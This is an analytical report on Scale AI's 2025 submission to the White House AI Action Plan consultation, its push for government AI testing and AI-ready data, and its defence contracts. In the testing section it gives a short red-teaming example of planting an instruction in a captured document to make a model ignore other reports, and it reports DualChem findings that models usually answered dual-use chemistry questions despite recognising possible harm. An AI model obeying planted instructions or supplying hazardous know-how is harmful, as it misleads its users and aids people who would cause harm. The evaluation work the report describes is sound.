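# Scale AI's 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan consultation

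## The consultation, the company and what it submitted

In March 2025 Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data, model testing and AI applications, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI policy. It was one of about ten thousand respondents to a public consultation. The policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", came out on July 23. Two days later, the company wrote in a blog post, *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" what it had recommended.

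### From executive order to Action Plan

The process started on January 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14179. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI order three days earlier, on taking office. According to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq, the new order made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and revoked any remaining AI policies that stood in the way of American innovation. It also directed the president's science adviser, the White House "AI and Crypto Czar" and the national security adviser to produce an action plan. They had 180 days, according to *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the consultation (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

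The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office, opened the consultation on February 6 with a notice formally issued by the National Science Foundation, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). A request for information (RFI) invites public comment without binding the agency to act on it. Anyone could answer until just before midnight on March 15. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages on any AI policy topic, and OSTP suggested about twenty, from chips and energy use to procurement, technical standards and export controls. OSTP promised only to take comments "into consideration". Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text in the plan without attribution, so it did not have to credit Scale for any ideas it used.

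On April 24, NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, put online the responses it had collected for OSTP. There were 10,068 after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The White House announced the release without explaining how the responses were sorted or weighed.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from the submissions and published the totals in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 submissions, about 93% of the total. Over nine in ten of those were very short and hostile, and around 95% concerned AI and copyright. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain real policy ideas, and counted 4,784 separate recommendations.

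Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, mostly wrote about global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation. Other AI companies concentrated on government procurement and AI's effects on markets. Scale's business, supplying frontier developers, puts it in the second group. Carvão and colleagues grouped the responses differently, using a language model to classify them. They counted 16 from big technology companies and 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, a category that would include Scale under their definitions. They also read 45 responses closely, but Scale's was not one of them, so their paper contains no independent account of what the company wrote.

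OSTP led the writing of the plan, which appeared one day after the 180-day deadline. In a briefing document for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) said the plan incorporated feedback from the more than 10,000 comments. The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommended actions under these pillars. The first pillar covers regulation, the workforce, model evaluation and the government's own use of AI. The second covers data centres, power and chips, and the third covers exports of American technology, export controls and biosecurity.

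### Scale AI before and after Meta

Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and then-chief executive, gave the fullest description of its business at the time when he testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on April 9, 2025, less than four weeks after the consultation closed. Scale had begun by preparing data for companies building self-driving cars. By 2025, according to *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025), it was selling what he called frontier data to Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Through a marketplace, Scale paid hundreds of thousands of people with expertise in some subject to improve the data that models learn from. They earned nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024.

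Scale had two other lines of business. It built AI applications for companies, including the magazine publisher Time, the law firm DLA Piper and Cisco, often using the customer's own data. It also worked for governments, mainly for the US Department of Defense but also for Qatar's government. Wang expected the next wave of this work to be in AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. Scale's submission advised that federal agencies and allied countries use more American AI. Scale stood to gain if they bought more AI, though that does not make its advice wrong.

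In June 2025, three months after the submission, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese report on Scale's new finance chief. Wang left to run Meta's AI work, and Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) describes his recruitment. He is now Meta's chief AI officer, though Sina Finance still lists him as Scale's chairman. When Scale made its submission in March 2025, it supplied several rival laboratories, none of which held a large stake in it, and Meta sent OSTP its own response. By the time Scale praised the finished plan in July, Meta owned nearly half of Scale.

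The company has since moved further towards business and government customers. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointment of deSouza, who took over on August 10, 2026, as part of that move. Scale's customers now include the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department. In early December 2026 it laid off dozens of people from the team that prepares data for the leading AI laboratories, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, citing a Business Insider story that Scale confirmed. That same week Fenkell (2026), writing for the company in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, restated its policy of not selling data to Chinese laboratories or training models for them.

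### What Scale sent

Searches of the government's archive and Scale AI's website did not find the full submission, though it is very likely among the 10,068 files. Scale has published similar later responses in full, one to the Commerce Department on a programme for exporting American AI and one to OSTP on speeding up American science. For March 2025 there is only an undated summary of about 650 words, with Scale's recommendations under four headings.

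- **Protect:** the administration should review existing export controls (the rules on which technology may go to which countries) before adding new ones, and enforce the ones it has more strictly.
- **Promote:** countries choosing between Western and Chinese technology should get full access to the American kind.
- **Unleash:** the federal government should start using AI in earnest, because it has fallen behind China's government in doing so.
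- **Innovate:** regulation should leave as much room as possible for innovation while keeping "proper guardrails", and the country should train people to build and evaluate AI systems.

Only the first of these comes with steps that an official could carry out. Under Unleash, Scale AI calls for "clear and decisive actions" but doesn't name any, although the document could be up to 15 pages long.

The summary doesn't discuss test and evaluation or AI-ready data, the two subjects that Scale had pressed on the government for years. Test and evaluation means measuring, before and during use, whether a system performs well and safely enough for a stated task. The word "evaluate" appears only once in the summary, in a list of job skills. AI-ready data is data that someone has cleaned, labelled, documented and made accessible so that AI systems can learn from it or use it.

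Scale AI had addressed both AI testing and the government's readiness for AI in other documents. In a 2023 framework for government adoption, Scale AI (2023) called for mandatory testing of any large language model on a government network and a data strategy at every agency. In October 2024, Scale AI (2024) asked Congress for AI-ready data requirements across the government and a law making the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, permanent. In an open letter from Wang to Trump on January 21, 2025, less than two months before the deadline, Scale AI proposed that all agencies become AI-ready by 2027 and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write standards for testing AI. Given this record, the submission may well have covered at least one of these subjects. But the summary does not show that it covered either, and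 Scale AI's documents differ too much to infer the contents of one from another.

The headings changed within weeks. In his April testimony Wang again presented four pillars, but they were now Dominate, Unleash, Innovate and Promote. "Dominate" meant dominance in data and centred on a National AI Data Reserve, a central store of government data for every agency's AI programmes. Protect was gone, and Wang mentioned export controls only in passing, as something that had helped the United States keep its lead in computing power "for the time being". The audience may explain some of this, since export controls fall mainly under the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Wang was addressing a different committee.

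By July the list was shorter still. In its post on the finished plan, Scale AI said its comments to OSTP had "emphasized three essential priorities: Promote, Unleash, and Innovate". The summary has four, starting with Protect, and Scale gave no reason for leaving that one out. The summary is better evidence of what Scale submitted, because Scale wrote it before the policies were announced, whereas it wrote the July post to welcome the published plan and point out where the two agreed. In a separate paragraph of the post, Scale said it appreciated the plan's intention to expand the "evaluation ecosystem", but did not say it had asked for this in March.

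### What a comment can achieve

It is fairly easy to show that Scale and the plan agree. Saying that Scale influenced the plan is a stronger claim, because it means the plan would have been different if Scale had submitted nothing.

Most research on this question concerns rulemaking, in which a federal agency proposes a binding regulation, collects public comments that it must by law consider, and then issues a final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research, and the findings are mixed. Early studies found little evidence that business comments carried special weight. Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017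 and 2023 and was more sceptical. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments, often ones they reject, to build a record that will hold up in court.

Regulatory capture, the usual worry about industry and regulators, occurs when regulated companies bend the rules to their own benefit. Tran and colleagues take up Carpenter's point that a rule can match what one group wanted without that group having captured the agency. The agency may have wanted the same thing all along, or other groups may have asked for it too.

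The new part of the paper tests one way firms could capture their regulators. Regulated firms know more about their technology than the government does, and they could in principle overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. To see whether this happens with AI, Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related dockets (proposed rules and requests for information) at 10 federal agencies. They removed very short attachments, mass-campaign letters and similar material, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

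Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except private individuals. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can overwhelm regulators with information through comments alone.

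This finding offers only limited reassurance, because it measures what commenters cited, not whether officials were persuaded. A company that can reach officials in other ways may not need to cite much, and Tran and colleagues point out that the AI industry has a large advantage in lobbying, in the media and in congressional testimony. In the first four months of 2025, Scale wrote an open letter to the president, answered the RFI and testified before a House committee. If one of its ideas did reach the drafters, it could have done so by a route other than the 15-page response.

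The Action Plan also differs from nearly everything studied in the older research because it is not a binding rule. An agency that makes a rule publishes a proposal first, so a researcher can compare the proposal with the final rule and see what changed after the comments came in. The White House published no draft of the plan, had no duty to reply to comments, and had reserved the right to use them without attribution. Good evidence of Scale's influence would be a proposal or phrase in the plan that also appears in Scale's submission and in hardly any other, or an account from someone who drafted the plan.

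A loose resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence. The comments contained roughly 46 recommendations for every action in the plan, so many respondents could find something of theirs in it. The ARC Prize Foundation (2025), which runs AI benchmarks, announced that all three of its recommendations were in the final text. One of them was for a diverse set of independent organisations to evaluate AI, which is close to the "evaluation ecosystem" that Scale praised. Both may be right about the overlap, but it is unlikely that both were responsible for it.

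Some of the agreement probably also came from Scale AI adopting the government's language. In its notice, the National Science Foundation told respondents at the outset that the plan would serve "America's AI dominance" and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A firm that wanted a hearing would naturally write in those terms, and Scale AI ends its summary by looking forward to helping fulfil "President Trump's mandate for U.S. AI dominance". The finished plan may use the same language simply because both documents drew on the January executive order.

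The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited what the government had done on all 103 of the AI Action Plan's recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It counted a recommendation as complete only if there was a public result.

| Status on August 27, 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The administration had finished or partly carried out 61 of the 103 recommendations, or 59%. Most of the evidence for this consists of guidance, solicitations, task forces and requests for information. The Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where the work needed construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. It could not verify 33 of the recommendations, though some of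 that work may be going on out of public view.

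## Testing AI systems before the government uses them

Scale AI's summary of its submission omits testing, but the company had been asking the US government for it since 2023. Over three years it proposed both a rule requiring agencies to test language models before using them and a service through which developers could have an outside evaluator check their models before release. Scale first proposed the service as voluntary.

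### The rule Scale proposed in 2023

Under Scale AI's 2023 framework, every language model on a government network would need to undergo a "risk-based" test, whoever built it. Each agency would set its own standard according to what it wanted the model to do. For example, Scale said a model for mission-critical intelligence analysis should meet a higher standard than one that compiles routine reports.

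Scale argued that agencies were about to spend millions of dollars on AI and that testing would keep them from buying poor systems. It also argued that people would lose trust in a system that turned out to be inaccurate or impossible to explain. The Defense Department was already considering a requirement to test language models before buying them, and Scale wanted every other agency to change its purchasing guidelines in a similar way.

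The framework is vague about when the test would happen. Scale formally recommends testing before deployment, but its advice on purchasing guidelines implies a test before the sale. This matters to vendors, who would lose the contract if their system failed before the sale. A later failure may only leave the agency with software it can't use. Scale also did not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

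In its October 2024 letter to congressional leaders, Scale AI argued that the AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, could help fill gaps in the science of measuring AI and promote American standards abroad. It said a law authorising the institute would let Congress set its direction and oversee it. Scale did not ask Congress to let the institute require anyone to take a test. It wanted the law to regulate how people use AI "rather than the underlying technology itself", which fits the 2023 proposal, under which an agency's use of a model triggers the test.

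In its later response to OSTP on speeding up American science, Scale AI still cited the 2023 framework to explain how it thinks agencies should govern and buy AI.

### How a test would work

The framework has no step-by-step procedure, but an agency that followed it would have to do roughly six things: define the use, set a passing standard, write the test, run it, decide whether to use the system, and test again when something changes. Suppose a defence agency wants one language model both to answer analysts' questions about a foreign army, using classified reports, and to compile weekly reports on vehicle maintenance. The numbers in this example are invented.

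The agency starts by writing down who will use the model, what material it will work from and what people will do with the output. How serious an error is depends on that use. An analyst might pass a false claim from the model to a commander, who acts on it, while a clerk who gets the wrong number of broken trucks can check the garage's records.

The agency then sets a limit on something it can count, such as the share of answers with at least one claim that the source documents do not support. It might accept 1% for intelligence analysis and 5% for maintenance reports. The right figure depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely somebody is to catch it in time.

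The test questions should come from past cases where the agency knows the right answer, with a separate set for each job. The agency also has to keep the questions secret, because if a developer trains a model on them, a good score shows only that the model has learned the test.

The agency then runs the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. If the model makes unsupported claims in 30 of its 1,000 answers for each job, or 3%, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%, allowing for chance. It would therefore pass for maintenance reports and fail for intelligence analysis, although it did equally well at both. With only 100 questions for each job, three errors would also be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the agency couldn't tell whether the model had met either standard.

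In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail so they can find problems that prepared questions miss. A tester might plant a sentence in a captured document telling the model to ignore every other report about tanks. In 2023 Scale called red teaming necessary but insufficient, because somebody still has to make sure the weaknesses it exposes get fixed.

An official can then approve the model for maintenance reports. For intelligence analysis, the official could refuse, or could let the model find relevant documents for analysts to read themselves. Finding documents would be a new use, and the model would have to meet a separate standard for it.

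The agency has to repeat the test when the developer updates the model, or when the agency connects the model to a new database or gives it new tools. The agency also has to replace the questions from time to time, because a question that every model answers correctly can't be used to distinguish a new model from an old one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones.

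All of this measures whether a model is good enough at a job, whereas national-security testing measures what a hostile person could do with it. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, testers should work out how much risk a model adds beyond the tools that person already has. They would look for the obstacle the model removes and any change in the speed, scale or expertise of an attack. A model that compiles flawless maintenance reports could still do badly on such a test. The distinction matters for Scale's record because its 2023 rule was about fitness for a job, while most of the government's visible testing since then has been about danger.

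### What Scale built for the government

Scale came closest to its 2023 proposal in a partnership with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced in February 2024. Scale said it would write benchmark tests for military uses, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, the reviews units write after an operation. The office would combine the scores with user feedback to identify models that were accurate, handled military terminology and were ready for use. Scale announced no pass marks, and no results appear to be public.

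A year later the AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, the government technology publication FedScoop reported in February 2025. According to Scale's announcement, Scale and the institute would write the tests together. Developers of any size could then voluntarily bring their models to Scale, test them once, and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its foreign counterparts. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing operations, which would be expensive, slow and probably still too small.

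These terms are a problem because they let the developer decide who sees the result. A company with a bad score could keep it private, and the institute would then learn mostly about the models that did well. The testing would still help a developer that wanted to improve its model, but it would be much less useful to an agency deciding whether to buy one.

The partnership continued as the government renamed the institute twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The first benchmark came out on October 28, 2026, about 20 months after the original announcement. The government chose chemistry as its subject, whereas Scale had suggested in 2025 that the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding.

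The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most are realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

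The models' handling of dangerous questions was more worrying than their scores. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, the project's research lead at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she told FedScoop, "We actually don't see this dependency."

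Scale also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, which researchers call uplift. Accuracy on a set of questions is only indirect evidence of uplift. A direct test would compare how novices do with and without the model.

### What other respondents asked for

Other respondents to the 2025 consultation also wanted tests, but they proposed different testers and focused on different risks. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute, that would include relief from state AI laws. Anthropic, whose submission Just Security compared with others, wanted the government to build its own capacity to test American and foreign models for national-security risks. The government would do much more of the work under Anthropic's plan than under Scale's 2025 proposal.

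The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, was concerned with a wider range of harms. CDT (2025) listed testing and evaluation alongside privacy, transparency and explainability, and argued that these principles already had support from both parties. It wanted the plan to build on two executive orders and a White House memo from Trump's first term, which were shrewd choices to cite to his second administration.

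The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a technology think tank, made adoption its first priority. It asked the administration to have agencies write AI strategies for each sector and use AI to modernise healthcare, disaster response and supply chains. Scale's 2023 rule could serve both groups' aims, because it would let an agency move quickly on low-risk uses while holding back dangerous ones.

### Testing in the Action Plan

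The White House gave evaluations their own section in the Action Plan. In the text covered by AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, the White House told NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines so that federal agencies could evaluate AI systems for their own missions. This instruction is the closest match to Scale's 2023 framework, since both have the agency judge a system against its own use. However, the White House offered agencies guidance rather than the mandate Scale had wanted.

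The plan also has the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds "for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings". A testbed lets researchers try a system under realistic conditions before anyone depends on it. Scale also asked for testbeds in its response on American science, but that response came after the plan and so can't have influenced it.

The White House put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, with their developers and other agencies, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also wanted the government to look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Scale was already developing tests with the institute before the consultation closed, so the continuation of that work is poor evidence that the submission changed anything.

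No passage in the plan makes testing a condition of purchase. The closest is an instruction to contract only with developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That condition concerns political slant, and the White House named no test that a model would have to pass. An agency could follow everything the plan says about evaluation and still buy a model it had never tested for the job.

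### Testing since the plan

CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In July 2026 it and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their measures was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

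No agency is publicly known to have used these evaluations to decide what to buy. A low hacking score wouldn't be enough to justify buying a model, since one that is bad at writing attacks could still leak data or give slanted answers. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used them widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in their behaviour and security.

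For American models, the government has relied on testing agreements with developers. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Later that month, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argued that such agreements were not enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had just decided for themselves who would get early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Scale argued that private companies should not choose who gets time to prepare. It also objected that developers controlled what evaluators tested and what the public learned.

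Scale proposed that government agencies choose the risks to examine and interpret the results. Outside evaluators would build and run the tests and report to the government, and developers would provide access to their models before release. Scale claimed that this "requires no new legislation or agencies". The important change from its 2025 terms is that the government would receive the findings whether or not the developer liked them.

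Scale wrote that a systematic approach "should be required", but without a new law it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused. It also claimed that the United States could not assess a new Chinese model within days. The Kimi K3 assessment came out two months later, only six days after Moonshot showed the model at a conference in Shanghai. That assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, but it suggests that the government was more capable than Scale had claimed.

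The administration kept its own testing scheme voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a 30-day window in which companies could give security agencies early access to their models most capable of hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gave the government no power to block a release. In August the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating models with several developers but would not publish it. "We can't have secret, voluntary rules," wrote Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, as Fortune (2026) reported. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, but secrecy is harder to defend for the rules on who tests what, because outsiders can't tell whether the government is following them.

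In December 2026 six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire external safety auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies, not the agencies that might buy from them, will hire the auditors.

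### Could Scale judge its own customers?

A testing requirement would be good business for Scale. It already sells a testing product, Scale Evaluation, and has listed OpenAI and the Defense Department's AI office among the product's users. It has sold training data to the developers whose models it would test, and it sells AI applications to the agencies that would rely on the results. Meta, which owns nearly half of Scale, competes with most of the other developers.

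These ties could distort a test even without outright cheating. An evaluator that gives a big customer a bad score might lose that customer's data contract. Staff who know the secret questions might also help make training data that resembles them, which would raise the customer's score without improving its model much. And Scale could be testing a rival's product while trying to sell its own to the same agency. Credit-rating agencies have long had a similar problem, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating.

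Scale's best reply is that without outside testing, the agency has to trust the developer's own results, and the developer has a larger stake in the score than Scale does. Companies that work with frontier models every day are also likely to know how those models fail. And Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government itself has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

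I think this reply justifies using outside evaluators, but it doesn't justify using Scale for every model.

An official who reads only the final scores is unlikely to notice if the questions were too easy or if the evaluator graded one company generously.

To separate the evaluator from the developer properly, the agency would have to choose and pay the evaluator itself, set the pass mark before seeing any scores, and receive the full results directly. The evaluator would disclose its owners and customers, and would not test systems from any company that owns it, buys data from it or competes with its owner. Staff who write test questions could not work on training data. A second laboratory would repeat a sample of the tests so that lenient grading could be detected.

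Scale would lose a lot of work under those rules. It could not test models from the four laboratories that Wang named as data customers in April 2025, and Meta's stake would raise doubts about its tests of Meta's other rivals. Scale could still write questions for the government, as it did for DualChem, but somebody else would have to grade most of the leading American models.

The government could test the systems itself. Britain's AI Security Institute designs and runs its own evaluations and, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Scale's 2025 warning about the cost of public testing may still hold for the thousands of ordinary uses that agencies have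 for AI, but it is less convincing for the small number of frontier models, where a conflict of interest would do the most damage. Public testers can also come under pressure. According to Axios, CAISI's previous director was pushed out after four days in the job, so a government laboratory would need some protection from the officials it reports to.

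## Making federal data usable and speeding up adoption

Even a model that passes its tests needs an agency's own records to work from. Wang told Congress in April 2025 that nearly all government data was unavailable for improving AI systems. Since 2023, Scale had been asking the government to make that data available.

### Turning records into AI-ready data

Scale AI used the Energy Department as an example in its 2023 framework. It said a language model could quickly find information that takes teams of researchers hours or days to search for by hand, but only if somebody prepared the department's "raw and siloed" data first. Scale did not describe the preparation. As a hypothetical example, engineers might want to ask a model why pumps keep failing at the department's nuclear clean-up sites.

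Somebody first has to find the records. The inspection reports may be on paper at one site, in spreadsheets at another and in a contractor's database at a third, and the contractor may own that database. A data team then cleans the records by turning the paper into searchable text, removing duplicates, and working out that "P-101" in one file is the same pump as "feed pump 1" in another.

Next, engineers label the reports with the cause of each failure, such as corrosion or a worn seal. The project can stall here because labeling takes so much time. At ten minutes each, 200,000 reports would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person. The department could instead have engineers label 5,000 reports in about 830 hours, let a model label the rest, and check a sample of the model's labels. If the engineers only want to search the reports, they may not need labels.

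The team also has to document the data. If one site stopped recording minor leaks in 2009 and nobody wrote that down, a model might wrongly show the site's pumps suddenly becoming more reliable.

Secrecy and privacy complicate the department's decision about who gets access. Some reports describe classified equipment and others name injured workers. A model trained on both could repeat either to someone who isn't allowed to see it, so it is safer to keep the records in a database that checks each user's permissions before passing anything to the model. Harmless records can also become sensitive when combined. Pump sizes and delivery dates together might reveal how much material a site handles, so a security officer could refuse to let the team combine them.

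Finally, somebody has to maintain the collection, because new reports keep arriving and staff correct old ones. If the department pays for the conversion but not for the upkeep, the model's answers will soon be based on out-of-date records.

The Energy Department had recognised several of these problems. In a later response to OSTP on American science, Scale AI cited a 2023 department report that identified as major barriers to using AI scattered responsibility for data, inconsistent standards and too little support for upkeep.

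### From data strategies to a national reserve

In 2023, Scale AI asked for a data strategy at every agency. It went further in October 2024, proposing a law that would require every agency to convert its raw data. Neither proposal included a deadline or a cost estimate.

In his April 2025 testimony, Wang proposed a National AI Data Reserve, which would hold "all relevant government data" for any agency's AI programmes to use. Agencies would make all their data AI-ready, and the government would build shared infrastructure so each agency could draw on the reserve cheaply. Wang also suggested tax credits or partnerships to get private companies to invest in data. He said the Defense Department was already working towards its own version.

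Scale's summary of its submission contains none of these proposals, and Wang presented the reserve to Congress only after the consultation had closed.

Wang did not say who would run the reserve, which records were "relevant", or whether private developers could train models on them. His complaint that government data was not improving "our AI systems" suggests that he wanted developers to have access, but he described the reserve as a service for agencies. Developer access would matter a great deal to people whose tax or medical records ended up in the reserve.

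Converting everything would probably also waste money, because whether data is ready depends on its use. Labels that help a model predict pump failures don't help somebody search for a contract. It would be more sensible for each agency to choose a use first and then prepare the records needed for it. That would mean less work for companies that prepare data, including Scale. According to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025), the first project under Scale's September 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was for AI-ready data and worth $40.7 million.

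Other respondents did ask OSTP to act on data. GenAI Collective (2025) recommended treating data as a strategic asset in the competition with China. Omaar (2025), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, proposed a National Data Foundation modelled on the National Science Foundation, which funds research. The new foundation would pay for datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, make public data easier for AI systems to use, and support tools that let organisations share data without exposing private details.

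Omaar argued that Britain's proposed National Data Library would mainly organise data that public bodies already held, whereas the United States often lacked the data altogether. This is also a good criticism of Scale's reserve, because putting every federal record in one place would not help answer questions on which nobody has collected data.

### Getting agencies to use AI

Under "Unleash", Scale AI had asked for faster government use of AI without naming any specific steps. In April, Wang proposed that Congress require every agency to set up, within a year, at least one agency-wide "flagship" programme using AI agents. Agencies had already listed more than 1,700 uses for AI, he said, but were stuck in research and pilot projects. He suggested that agents could help with permits, regulatory backlogs and military planning under human supervision.

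A deadline would force agencies to choose something and finish it, unlike a list of 1,700 possible uses. But Wang's timetable was odd, because he wanted the agents by April 2026 and gave no date for the data reserve that he said would lay the foundation for them. In his January letter to Trump, he had given agencies until 2027 to become AI-ready. Together, the two proposals could require an agency to launch its flagship programme before its data was ready.

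Wang also claimed that no federal agency had "truly made progress implementing AI in any meaningful way". But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The increase could include many small pilots, so Wang may have been right that few uses had changed how an agency worked. Some uses need little preparation. For example, Lehane told OSTP that OpenAI and the Energy Department's national laboratories had just brought together 1,500 scientists to use OpenAI's tools.

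### Faster contracts and Thunderforge

Scale AI complained in 2023 that the government had designed its purchasing process for things like aircraft carriers. The process can take years, and software may be out of date by the time an agency buys it. Scale wanted other agencies to copy the Defense Department's Tradewinds marketplace, through which it had recently won a contract in what it called near record time. Companies offer their products on Tradewinds in videos. According to Scale's page for government buyers, officials can treat these products as having already been through a competition and buy them without further justification.

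Scale also favours "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal federal purchasing regulations. It signed one with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in September 2025, worth up to $100 million over five years. In May 2026 the office raised the limit to $500 million. Any part of the department can use the agreement to order any Scale product without a new competition, and the office pays part of the cost, according to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). Army, Navy and Marine Corps units have used it. Scale's public-sector head, Dan Tadross, said in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract.

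The $500 million is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may spend much less. The Pentagon has since renamed the office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

Scale's best-known military project is Thunderforge, which helps officers plan operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded Scale the prototype contract on March 5, 2025, ten days before the consultation closed. Scale supplies the AI agents, Anduril supplies its Lattice software and Microsoft supplies language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted a system that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and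 run simulated wargames to compare courses of action. The commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first, with others to follow if it worked well.

By autumn 2026 both commands were using it. Scale AI's advertisement for its e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims that AI agents cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest of the e-book, reports more narrowly that planning teams in independent tests completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of the control groups. Mission analysis, in which planners work out what their orders require, is only one stage of planning. The digest attributes the tests to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and does not give the number of teams.

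A mission analysis that used to take ten hours might now take about six and a half. That would help a staff under pressure, but it is not evidence that the plans would work better in a war. Results have varied across military uses of AI, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early ones had not lived up to the hype.

### The comparison with China

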